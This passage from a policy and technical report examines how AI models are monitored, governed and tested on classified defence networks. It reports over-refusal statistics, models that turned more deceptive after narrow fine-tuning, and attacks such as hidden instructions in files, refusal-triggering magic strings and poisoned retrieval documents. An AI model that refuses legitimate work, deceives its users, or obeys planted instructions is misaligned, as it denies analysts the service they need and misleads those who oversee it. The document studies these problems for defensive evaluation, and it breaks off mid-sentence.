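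The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a product's first installation includes building an environment that later versions can reuse. Thirty days may well be enough for those versions if most tests run automatically. The tests most likely to be done poorly in that time are those that need skilled people, such as comparing summaries with the original documents and adapting attacks to the new model. If the department runs four models and each vendor issues a new version every two months, staff will also have to complete 24 rounds of testing a year, or about one every fortnight.

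A department could meet the deadline more safely by releasing a new model in stages. Analysts would first use it for questions and summaries, with the old model still available for comparison. The new model's tools would stay off until it had passed the tests with hostile documents.

The department ordered the removal of Anthropic's models around the beginning of March 2026, and Michael counted 90% of classified work as moved to other models by 10 September. That much of the migration took roughly six months, slightly less than adding one product to an unclassified portal. A likely reason is that much of the work ran inside Palantir's products, which were already in service, and a new model in an authorised system seldom needs a new ATO.

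The department hasn't published the tests it repeated or the error rates before and after. The migration is good evidence that the department can replace a vendor within months, but weak evidence that the new models do the work as well as the old ones. Michael's remarks about what users prefer suggest that they do, but he was defending a change he had championed.

### What the logs contain and who may read them

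Department policy requires monitoring, but an authorising official may accept the risk of going without it if the reasons are in writing. For the shipping system, each log entry should contain the user's identity, the time, the question, the passages retrieved, the tool requests and their results, the answer, and any refusal or human approval. It should also identify the exact model version, which investigators need to reproduce an answer after the model has changed.

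A log entry needs the combined label of everything in it, such as (Top Secret, {HERON}) if the prompt included the HERON emails. Someone who reviewed every entry would therefore need access to every compartment on the system. Few people have that access, and giving it to a monitoring team would make the team a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

One solution is to split the log. A summary record holds the user, the time, the model version and the number of documents retrieved, while the text stays inside the compartment. Security officers watch the summaries, and when something looks odd they ask a reviewer from HERON to read the text. The summaries may themselves need a high label, because membership of a compartment can be secret. Splitting the log can also make misuse harder to spot, because misuse spread across five compartments may look minor to each reviewer.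 Administrators who run the model shouldn't be able to edit either part of the log.

An insider's requests pass the access filter, so reviewers have to look for unusual patterns. An analyst might ask about subjects outside their assignment, keep rewording a refused request, or draw on far more reports than colleagues in the same job. The tailoring guide's list of controls includes monitoring accounts for atypical use and handling insider threats. The system should count the documents behind each answer as well as downloads, because someone who asks for 200 summaries, each based on 50 different reports, has extracted the substance of 10,000 reports without opening any of them.

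Automated alerts help, but most will be false. Suppose 50,000 people each make 20 requests a day, and ten of those million requests are misuse. A monitor catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- genuine alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: about 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000
- share of alerts that are genuine: 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%

At five minutes each, these alerts would take 84 hours a day to review, which is full-time work for about ten people with the right clearances. Combining alerts on the same user over several weeks would reduce the load. An attacker can increase it on purpose, and the Department of Defense warns of queries designed to make monitoring more expensive.

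Breaches of a usage policy are harder to detect than theft. An officer who uses the model to sift citizens' messages may have permission to read every one of them, so the access records look normal. To find the breach, reviewers would have to know what the policy forbids and read the exchanges with the model. If the rule exists only in a contract, someone has to tell them about it. Vendors run automated classifiers to detect breaches on their public services, but they need the government's agreement to do so on a classified network.

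### Incidents that the vendor can't see

A vendor that runs a public service can spot a new kind of attack in one customer's traffic and protect its other customers. On a classified network, the vendor may not learn about an attack unless the government reports it.

In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for "control incidents", in which an agent takes a significant action with real-world effects that its user didn't intend. Their examples are reaching unauthorised systems, moving sensitive data and exploiting vulnerabilities to gain access. The guidance is mainly about training and evaluation, but such incidents can also happen in deployment. The agencies recommend the guidance particularly to people who protect national security systems.

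Suppose an agent on the secret network sends informant reports to the wrong section. A sensible response would go roughly like this:

1. Staff switch off the agent's tools and cancel its credentials.
2. They save the logs, the documents, the settings and the model's hash before anyone restarts or updates anything.
3. They remove the reports from every place they reached, including mailboxes, indexes, caches, saved notes and backups. If anyone has since trained an adapter on them, it has to go too.
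4. They replay the episode on an isolated copy, changing one thing at a time to find the cause.
5. They write an unclassified version with invented names, confirm that it produces the same fault, and have a reviewer approve its release to the vendor.
6. They put the vendor's fix through the usual import checks and repeat the tests for a new model or new software.

The fifth step is the most likely to fail, because the fault may disappear when staff take out the secret details. The vendor would then need cleared engineers who can come to the system. If it has none, the government may have to work around a fault that only the vendor could fix, while other customers keep using the same model without knowing about the fault. A vendor that finds a dangerous fault in its public service also needs a named contact to warn, who can act on the warning inside the classified network.

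People with access to logs may still not read them. Anthropic had access to the records of its own test incidents in 2026 but didn't discover one from January until July. A department that takes over monitoring from a vendor has to assign people to it and check that they notice problems, for example by staging a harmless misuse and timing how long they take to report it.

### Acceptance checklist

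| Control | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | A signed ATO that states the permitted information types and conditions, with an owner and a date for each open weakness |
| Isolation | Dated results of connection attempts from every machine, signed by the person responsible for the boundary |
| Imported files | Matching hashes, a verified signature, and a record of how staff obtained the public key |
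| Document access | Results from test accounts that asked for forbidden documents, including an account recently removed from a compartment |
| Weights | Records of two-person approvals and a measured test of the limit on outgoing data |
| Serving software | A list of components, the latest scan, and the time staff took to install the last urgent fix |
| Model origin | The developer's account of training, and a list of the restrictions it trained into the model |
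| Agent limits | Every tool and permission, with records of blocked actions from an adaptive attack |
| Model replacement | Results for the old and new versions on the same tests, and a successful rehearsal of restoring the old one |
| Monitoring | The reviewers' names and compartments, and the time they took to report a staged misuse |
| Incident response | A report of a full rehearsal, including an unclassified example sent to the vendor and the vendor's reply |

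## Setting limits on model behaviour and deciding who enforces them

An authorising official accepts the security risk of running a system, but someone must also set the rules for what cleared users may ask the model to do. On a public service, the vendor sets most of those rules, builds them in and watches for breaches. On a classified network, the vendor may never see a prompt, so whether its rules have any effect depends on where it put them.

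Suppose the department has bought phone location records from a data broker. An officer who is authorized to read them loads them into the model and asks for a list of everyone who attended a protest in an American city. The access filter would not block the request, because the officer is allowed to see the records. To prevent this use, someone has to train the model to refuse, add a runtime safeguard, or write a ban into the usage policy.

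### Training, runtime safeguards and usage policy

A trained refusal is part of the weights, which stay fixed after installation. To change it, the vendor has to train a new model and get it approved, or the government has to retrain the one it has, which requires usable weights and skilled staff. Anyone with a login can check a trained refusal by sending sample requests, but this tests only the wordings they try. The refusal fails when the prompt leaves out the information that would trigger it. If an officer removes the column headings from a table of location data and asks which device numbers were within 200 metres of a certain point between two and four o'clock, the model has no way to know that the devices belonged to protesters, or to Americans. A trained refusal can also block legitimate work, and no official on the network can switch it off for one urgent case.

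Whoever operates a runtime safeguard can change it without changing the model's weights, for instance by raising the score at which it blocks a request. The safeguard can also compare requests over time. An officer who has asked about a set of phones will probably ask next whose they were, and a safeguard that examines both questions together is more likely to recognise surveillance. Checking a safeguard requires access to its settings and records, because a user who never sees a blocked request can't tell whether it is working or switched off. Safeguards miss some misuse and flag some honest work, and they go out of date as users find new ways to word requests.

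A usage policy changes when both parties sign new terms. It can include distinctions that software could rarely apply, such as the difference between records collected under a warrant and records bought without one. On a classified network, the people who can check compliance normally work for the government. To tell whether an officer's request for a list broke the policy, they have to find out why the officer wanted it. If they don't check, the officer gets the list and the vendor still believes that the ban is being followed. Even if the vendor finds out, it can often do little except end the contract, and the officer would still have the list.

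### Claude Gov

The lawsuit over Anthropic's exclusion as a supply-chain risk produced an unusually detailed account of the limits one vendor sets. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) describes Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work that the department had used since March 2025 through Anthropic's partners' platforms. The government did not dispute the description.

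Anthropic trained Claude Gov, which the court calls "specially tailored", differently from its commercial models. An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, suggests why. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Trained refusals that make sense for the public can obstruct a government laboratory, so a government version has to refuse less.

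Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block a request or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't read the scores, so the scores can help enforce its rules only if someone on the government's side reads them and acts.

The remaining limits were in the usage policy. By January 2026 the department's version permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery.

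The officer's protest list would probably have broken the contract under these terms. Claude Gov might have refused to write it, depending on the wording, and the monitor might have given the prompt a high score. But Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told the company.

### The "any lawful use" instruction

In autumn 2025, while discussing whether to add Claude to its GenAI.mil portal, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In the strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, which also set the 30-day target for new models, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

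According to the district court, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The court also recorded Emil Michael's claim that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, someone has to grant any exceptions to a ban, and a commander in the middle of an operation has good reason not to want that person to be a company executive. A department that runs several vendors' models would also have to track several sets of rules.

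Anthropic based its argument partly on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the bans reflected how these particular models behave and fail. The company thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

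The protest list shows why the word "lawful" doesn't settle what is allowed. American law restricts wiretapping closely but is much less clear about records that an agency buys, so the officer's request might or might not be lawful. The department's own lawyers would usually judge that first, and few outsiders could challenge their decision because the network is secret. Some of the rules on autonomous weapons are also department policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without Congress. The government's strongest argument is about who should decide, and it would hold even if Anthropic were right about what Claude can't do. But it is no reason to think that existing law already covers the uses Anthropic was worried about.

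### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes. OpenAI argues that the technical arrangements and narrower contract clauses will enforce its limits.

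OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the safeguards around the model. It runs and updates the classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, and says this will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it will not supply a model without safety training.

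The contract's wording is weaker than the list of red lines. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department relaxed its policy and no law required human control, the clause would forbid little. OpenAI responds that the contract ties the department to today's laws and policies even if they change later. The wording it published gives the 2023 date of the directive on autonomous weapons, but no date for the general reference to department policy.

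The February text on surveillance ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An amendment of 2 March made it much stronger by adding that the system "shall not be intentionally used" to put Americans under surveillance at home, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This ban would clearly cover the officer's protest list. According to OpenAI, the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap where Anthropic had expressed concern, because a model that gathers more about Americans than its user wanted would not breach the ban.

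OpenAI also argues that supplying its models only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. A drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio would need one. But a weapon with a working link could take instructions from a model in a data centre, so the limit on such weapons depends on the classifiers and the contract.

### The dispute over "safety theater"

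On the day of OpenAI's agreement, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a memo that the safety layer OpenAI and the department had agreed on was "safety theater". The memo became public in early March, and the government later cited it in court. OpenAI had already argued in its announcement that its layered approach gave better protection than that of other AI companies, which it said had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

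Both companies were describing a competitor, but the district court's findings support OpenAI's factual claims about Claude Gov. Anthropic had no working safeguard to make users comply with its contract, apart from whatever refusals remained in the model. If OpenAI's classifiers operate as described, they could block the officer's request, which Claude Gov's monitor could not do.

Amodei's criticism is harder to test because OpenAI has published no figures on what its classifiers catch on classified networks. A classifier usually has only the text of a request and an answer, which is enough to recognise an explicit order to track protesters. But the contract's limits depend on facts that the text seldom establishes, such as whether the people in a dataset are Americans or whether an intelligence officer has a proper foreign purpose. The safety stack therefore probably stops some flagrant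 misuse but enforces the terms that depend on such facts poorly.

Contract records have raised another doubt about OpenAI's discretion. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the news site The Intercept sued for the department's AI contracts and received an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

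The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows OpenAI accepting a version with the same number. But an agency could easily release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is unqualified. Whichever account is right, the department wanted a model that would seldom refuse, as well as permission in a contract.

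### Google and xAI

Google's agreement followed in April 2026. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), the agreement allows "all lawful use", and Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

According to PYMNTS, which cited a report by The Information, Google's contract describes the system as "not intended" for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and adds that it "should not be used" in these ways. Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, and the phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, an officer who checked the protest list by hand might be within the terms. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a researcher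 at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

Much less is public about xAI. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* lists xAI and OpenAI as existing suppliers of classified AI. xAI also signed one of the 2025 prototype contracts, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that by September the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether xAI kept any control over how the department uses Grok.

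| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with a ban on intentional domestic surveillance and conditional limits on autonomous weapons | All lawful use, with a statement that some uses are "not intended" |
| Training | Tailored for government users | Safety-trained models only | Not public |
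| Runtime safeguard | Records risk scores but can't block | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | Settings that Google adjusts at the government's request |
| What the vendor can check | Neither prompts nor scores | Enough to verify its red lines, by its own account | Not public |
| Vendor's continuing role | Delivers new models and answers feedback | Operates safeguards and provides cleared staff | Changes settings on request |

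### The procurement clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts federal agencies use to buy commercial products, tried to settle the question of refusals in its standard terms. Its clause shows how officials drafted security duties and rules on behaviour together, though it does not by itself govern the Defense Department's own classified agreements.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under its terms, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The same paragraph required vendors to protect government data from unauthorised access, keep it apart from other customers' data, and delete it at the end of the contract.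 The draft therefore combined data-security duties with a limit on vendor refusals, although neither depended on the other. A vendor can encrypt and delete data in the same way regardless of how often its model refuses requests.

GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn concluded in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) that the ban seemed aimed at filters applied while the model runs. A vendor could have complied by removing its filters and leaving the trained refusals in place. But an official whose request failed might have noticed little difference, since a refusal does not necessarily show whether it came from a filter or from the model's training.

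After criticism from industry, GSA removed the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals from its June draft but kept the duties on handling data, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins explained in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The replacement licence, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), covered only the work defined in the contract and, unless the parties specified otherwise, the model's "commercially available features". A vendor could reasonably argue that those features included the model's usual refusals.

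GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA must still hold a public comment period before making the clause a permanent regulation. Will's list of changes since June, in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), does not include a return of the ban on refusals.

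The current clause still covers behaviour as well as data. Vendors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The government may test models for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley Rein. A vendor that wants to keep a particular ban should therefore get it into the contract rather than rely on its standard policy.

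GSA dropped its list of "unbiased AI principles", and one procurement scholar responded with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, remained concerned that officials could reject a vendor by labelling content "ideological", Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). The seven-day notice is less controversial, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban on refusals in the March draft, which also contained an early version of the notice. Officials evidently wanted a warning when a model's guardrails became weaker, even while they were trying to stop vendors from using some of them.

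### Enforcement needs access

A security requirement can weaken a vendor's limits on model behaviour even if it doesn't mention refusals. GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let a vendor's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Pullin and colleagues found limits on human access in the June version too. The rule protects officials' prompts from curious employees, but it could also prevent an employee from reading a flagged exchange to see whether an officer was compiling a list of protesters.

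A vendor that wants to enforce its own rules on a classified network needs some continuing access, and security staff have to treat that access as a possible way in for attackers. OpenAI's classifier updates, for example, bring in outside software that can block an analyst's work, so each update has to pass the same checks as any other import. If an attacker tampered with an update, the classifier might reject every question about one port during a crisis. But if inspection takes two weeks and the vendor issues weekly updates, the installed classifier will always be out of date.

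To verify compliance with the contract, the vendor also needs information from the classified network, but even a count of blocked requests might reveal that an office had suddenly become interested in a particular country. The vendor could accept a short report with fixed fields, which a guard can check. Such a report might confirm that the classifiers were running and had flagged 40 requests, but it wouldn't establish whether any of those requests broke the contract.

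Cleared vendor staff can read the exchanges inside the network, but that makes them insiders with unusual access who need the same monitoring as any administrator. They may also be unable to tell their employer what they find. An OpenAI engineer who discovered a breach could discuss the details only with people who had clearance and a need-to-know, and the executives who would decide whether to end the contract might have neither.

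The department and the vendor could share control of the classifier instead. The government would run it on its own machines, and both sides would have to sign off on any change, so neither could quietly weaken it. An independent inspector with the right clearances would read a sample of flagged exchanges and tell the vendor only whether the contract had been broken. This would remove the vendor's standing connection to the network, but both sides would have to trust the inspector, and urgent fixes would have to wait for both to sign.

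Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov after delivery, which avoided most of these risks but meant Anthropic had to rely on the department's word. The department still excluded Anthropic as a security risk, while accepting OpenAI, which says it has a much larger continuing role inside the system.

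## Testing whether behaviour limits can change without weakening security

The department wants models that seldom refuse, and vendors can supply them by retraining. Before the department installs such a model, evaluators need to know whether the retraining also made it easier to hijack, more likely to leak secrets or less honest. In most software, engineers can change what users may do without touching the security code, but that may not be possible with a language model whose refusals come from training.

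### The Hydra principle

In the early 1970s, researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hydra, the kernel (innermost part) of an operating system for a computer made of up to 16 linked minicomputers. They wanted users to be able to write their own file systems and job schedulers, and to run several versions side by side. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA* (Levin, Cohen and colleagues, 1975) explains that the design was based on separating policies, which are rules for making decisions, from mechanisms, the software that carries out or enforces those decisions. For example, the kernel switched between programs, but programs outside it could decide which ran next, according to *The Hydra System*. Someone could therefore rewrite the scheduling rule without touching the code that protected one user's files from other users.

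Wulf (1981), in *HYDRA/C.mmp*, explained that the kernel had to provide protection because the rest of the operating system consisted of ordinary user programs. The kernel also had to avoid imposing policies so that users could try their own. But Wulf called this separation of protection from policy a "compromise goal", because practical problems ruled out leaving every policy decision to users' programs.

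The document filter on a classified network follows the same principle. When an official removes an analyst from the HERON compartment, the access list changes but the filter's code doesn't. The filter enforces the list equally well whether or not the list is sensible. This works because the list and the code are stored separately, and because the code applies exactly the list it receives.

Neither condition holds for a trained refusal. The weights contain no list of forbidden subjects that an engineer could edit, and the weights that produce a refusal may also affect whether the model obeys a hidden instruction or which ships it includes in a summary. Changing the policy therefore also changes the mechanism, and engineers can find the other effects only by experiment.

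### What else changes when a model refuses less

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment, which was run at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. The researchers started with a model that answered only 3.0% of 221 legitimate questions written by US Army veterans. They edited its weights to reduce refusals by different amounts and tested each version on other tasks. The last three columns show changes relative to the original model's scores.

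| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Military tasks | General tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | – | – | – |
| Moderate reduction | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| Strong reduction | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |

TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so a lower score means more false answers but not necessarily more lying. Scores on school mathematics hardly changed at any level of editing. FitzGerald and colleagues read cases that the original model got right and a heavily edited version got wrong, and found no pattern except that the reasoning was wrong more often. They conclude that military models need to be trained from scratch without the safety data that causes refusals. That conclusion suits a company that builds such models, but the measurements are still useful to anyone considering the cheaper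 method of editing an existing model.

Side effects can also appear in work that never provokes a refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked two open models, and a version of each with its refusals removed, whether Polish shares would rise or fall. Each of the four made 5,400 decisions from the same briefings, and the original models never refused. The edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7.4 points for Alibaba's Qwen. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen. None of the four had any real skill at forecasting, so the edited versions were more inclined to predict a rise but no better at judging when one would happen. Removing refusals could similarly change the estimate an analyst gets when asking how likely a ship is to be smuggling. However, both edited versions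 came from a single outside source, and a vendor's own retraining might not have this effect.

Fewer refusals can also help with security work. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a Gemma model and a public version edited to refuse less could find and fix software flaws. The edited version was better at repairs. In the Java tests, 32.8% of its patches compiled, compared with 9.0% of the original's. The original did better on several simpler tasks, such as classifying flaws, especially when the prompts used neutral wording.

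The coupling also works in the other direction, since training for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning seven chat models three times each on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Refusals weakened in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points. Data for narrow tasks mostly had little effect, but school mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 points. An agency that fine-tunes a model to teach it a report format could therefore unintentionally change the model's behaviour limits.

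These models' internal calculations still differed between harmful and harmless requests after the refusals had weakened. Recognising harmful requests and refusing them are therefore at least partly separate, even though both depend on the weights.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on bad examples can have much larger side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it in many other models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data.

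In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets to find out which behaviours change. They tested each fine-tuned model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using about 400 questions per kind and excluding questions on the training data's subject. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control version on the same prompts with good answers. The control versions barely changed, so the effect came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning alone.

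Domingues and colleagues measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, if deceptive answers rose from 60% to 77%, the change would be 0.17 ÷ 0.40 = 0.425. The table gives averages over the datasets for five of the eight models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
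| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 |

Deception rose sharply in both Gemma models while their refusal rates went up slightly, so an evaluator who checked only refusals would have missed the rise in deception. Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest case of no effect. The researchers suggest that its unusual architecture may have shielded it, because their adapters left much of the network untouched. If so, a different training method might still affect it. They trained each model only once on each dataset and used other models to score the answers. Deceptive answers were already common before the fine-tuning, at 46 to 70%.

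*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a separate experiment in fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a dedicated honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly explains why such different behaviours change together. The researchers identified a small part of a model's internal activity that seemed to be involved in all of them, and blocked it throughout the fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random part of the same size left them at 27.5%. The behaviours apparently depend on some of the same internal activity, so developers may be able to stop them from changing together.

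These experiments used deliberately bad training data. A vendor that wants a model to answer lawful questions about explosives would train it on accurate answers, so emergent misalignment on this scale is unlikely. But even a narrow change could affect other behaviour, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that had seemed largely cured of emergent misalignment showed it again when their standing instructions described them as, for example, "a direct, honest assistant". Evaluators should therefore test the model with the exact standing instructions that the department will use.

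### Indirect evidence on prompt injection

None of these studies tested the same model's resistance to prompt injection, or its tendency to leak, before and after someone reduced its refusals. That comparison matters most for an agent on a secret network, and the available evidence on it is indirect.

Training a model to refuse less may also make it less resistant to hidden instructions. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent may resist such an instruction. It may reject the instruction as illegitimate, or it may carry on with its task because the instruction is irrelevant to it. Reducing refusals would probably weaken only the first kind of resistance. The usual measure of resistance counts both kinds as successes, so testers can't use it to predict how much resistance a model would lose.

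Training clearly makes a large difference to how well a model resists prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. The contest did not show which part of the training was responsible.

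Studies of jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, have had mixed results. According to *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), fine-tuning on legal or cybersecurity data made models easier to jailbreak while leaving their general abilities largely intact. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that how vulnerable a model becomes depends on the training method. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, one method taught the task about as well but left the model much less vulnerable.

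A developer can also bring the model closer to Hydra's design. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes training GPT-5-Mini to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. The trained version resisted prompt injection better and was safer when its standing instructions included safety rules. Here the model's ability to follow the operator's rules is the mechanism, and the text of the rules is the policy. The department could edit that text without retraining, so the weights that resist hidden instructions would stay the same. The mechanism is still much less dependable than Hydra's kernel, because the model may follow some rules better than others and will sometimes break each of them.

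### Refusal as a loss of service

If the model refuses to answer a legitimate question, the analyst is no better off than if the server had failed. Mistaken refusals therefore reduce availability, and an attacker may be able to cause them.

How often refusals occur depends heavily on the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues tested 31 public models on 221 questions that veterans had chosen to be realistic but likely to provoke refusals. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2%. On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military doctrine, the highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions. But the refusals tended to be on high-consequence subjects, such as the treatment of detainees and when troops may open fire, so an office could use a model for months without trouble and then get a refusal during an emergency.

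Some of these failures come from outside the model's weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank response to 12.8% of the veterans' questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to runtime guardrails.

Cyber defenders have similar trouble because they use many of the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised defensive competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not remove the difference.

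An attacker can exploit this sensitivity. The smugglers who hid instructions in their laptop's files could instead add text about building a weapon, hoping the agent would refuse to read the file. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) described spyware that opened with forbidden text, apparently to make AI scanners stop before they reached the harmful code. Conventional scanning methods still worked.

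Anthropic had inadvertently provided an even simpler method by publishing a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explained that anyone who got the string into a document or a tool's output could stop the model. If the string stayed in the conversation history, every later request failed too. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

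The attack can be selective. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), researchers planted documents designed to stop a search-based assistant from answering one chosen question. The search program retrieved them over 97% of the time for that question and never for unrelated ones. An enemy could use such a document to block questions about one port while the assistant answered others normally. Poisoned training data can also plant refusals on chosen subjects, and *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) found that further fine-tuning weakened these refusals but did not remove them.

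Attackers can still provoke refusals if these are moved from the model's weights to a runtime safeguard. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that they can deliberately trigger a safeguard's false alarms. Frichette recommends software that detects a refusal, removes the text that caused it and passes the job to a person if necessary. A sudden rise in refusals should also alert security staff.

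A model that refuses less is harder to disable in this way, but it may be easier to misdirect. Reducing refusals could therefore improve availability while weakening the integrity of the model's answers, so an evaluator has to measure both.

### A paired test

The evaluator can compare two behaviour settings, the current refusals and the reduced ones, under both light and strict external restrictions. Under light restrictions, the agent can search the whole archive and message anyone. Under strict ones, the document filter and the limits on tools and recipients are switched on. The test should run on an isolated copy of the system with invented secrets, as follows:

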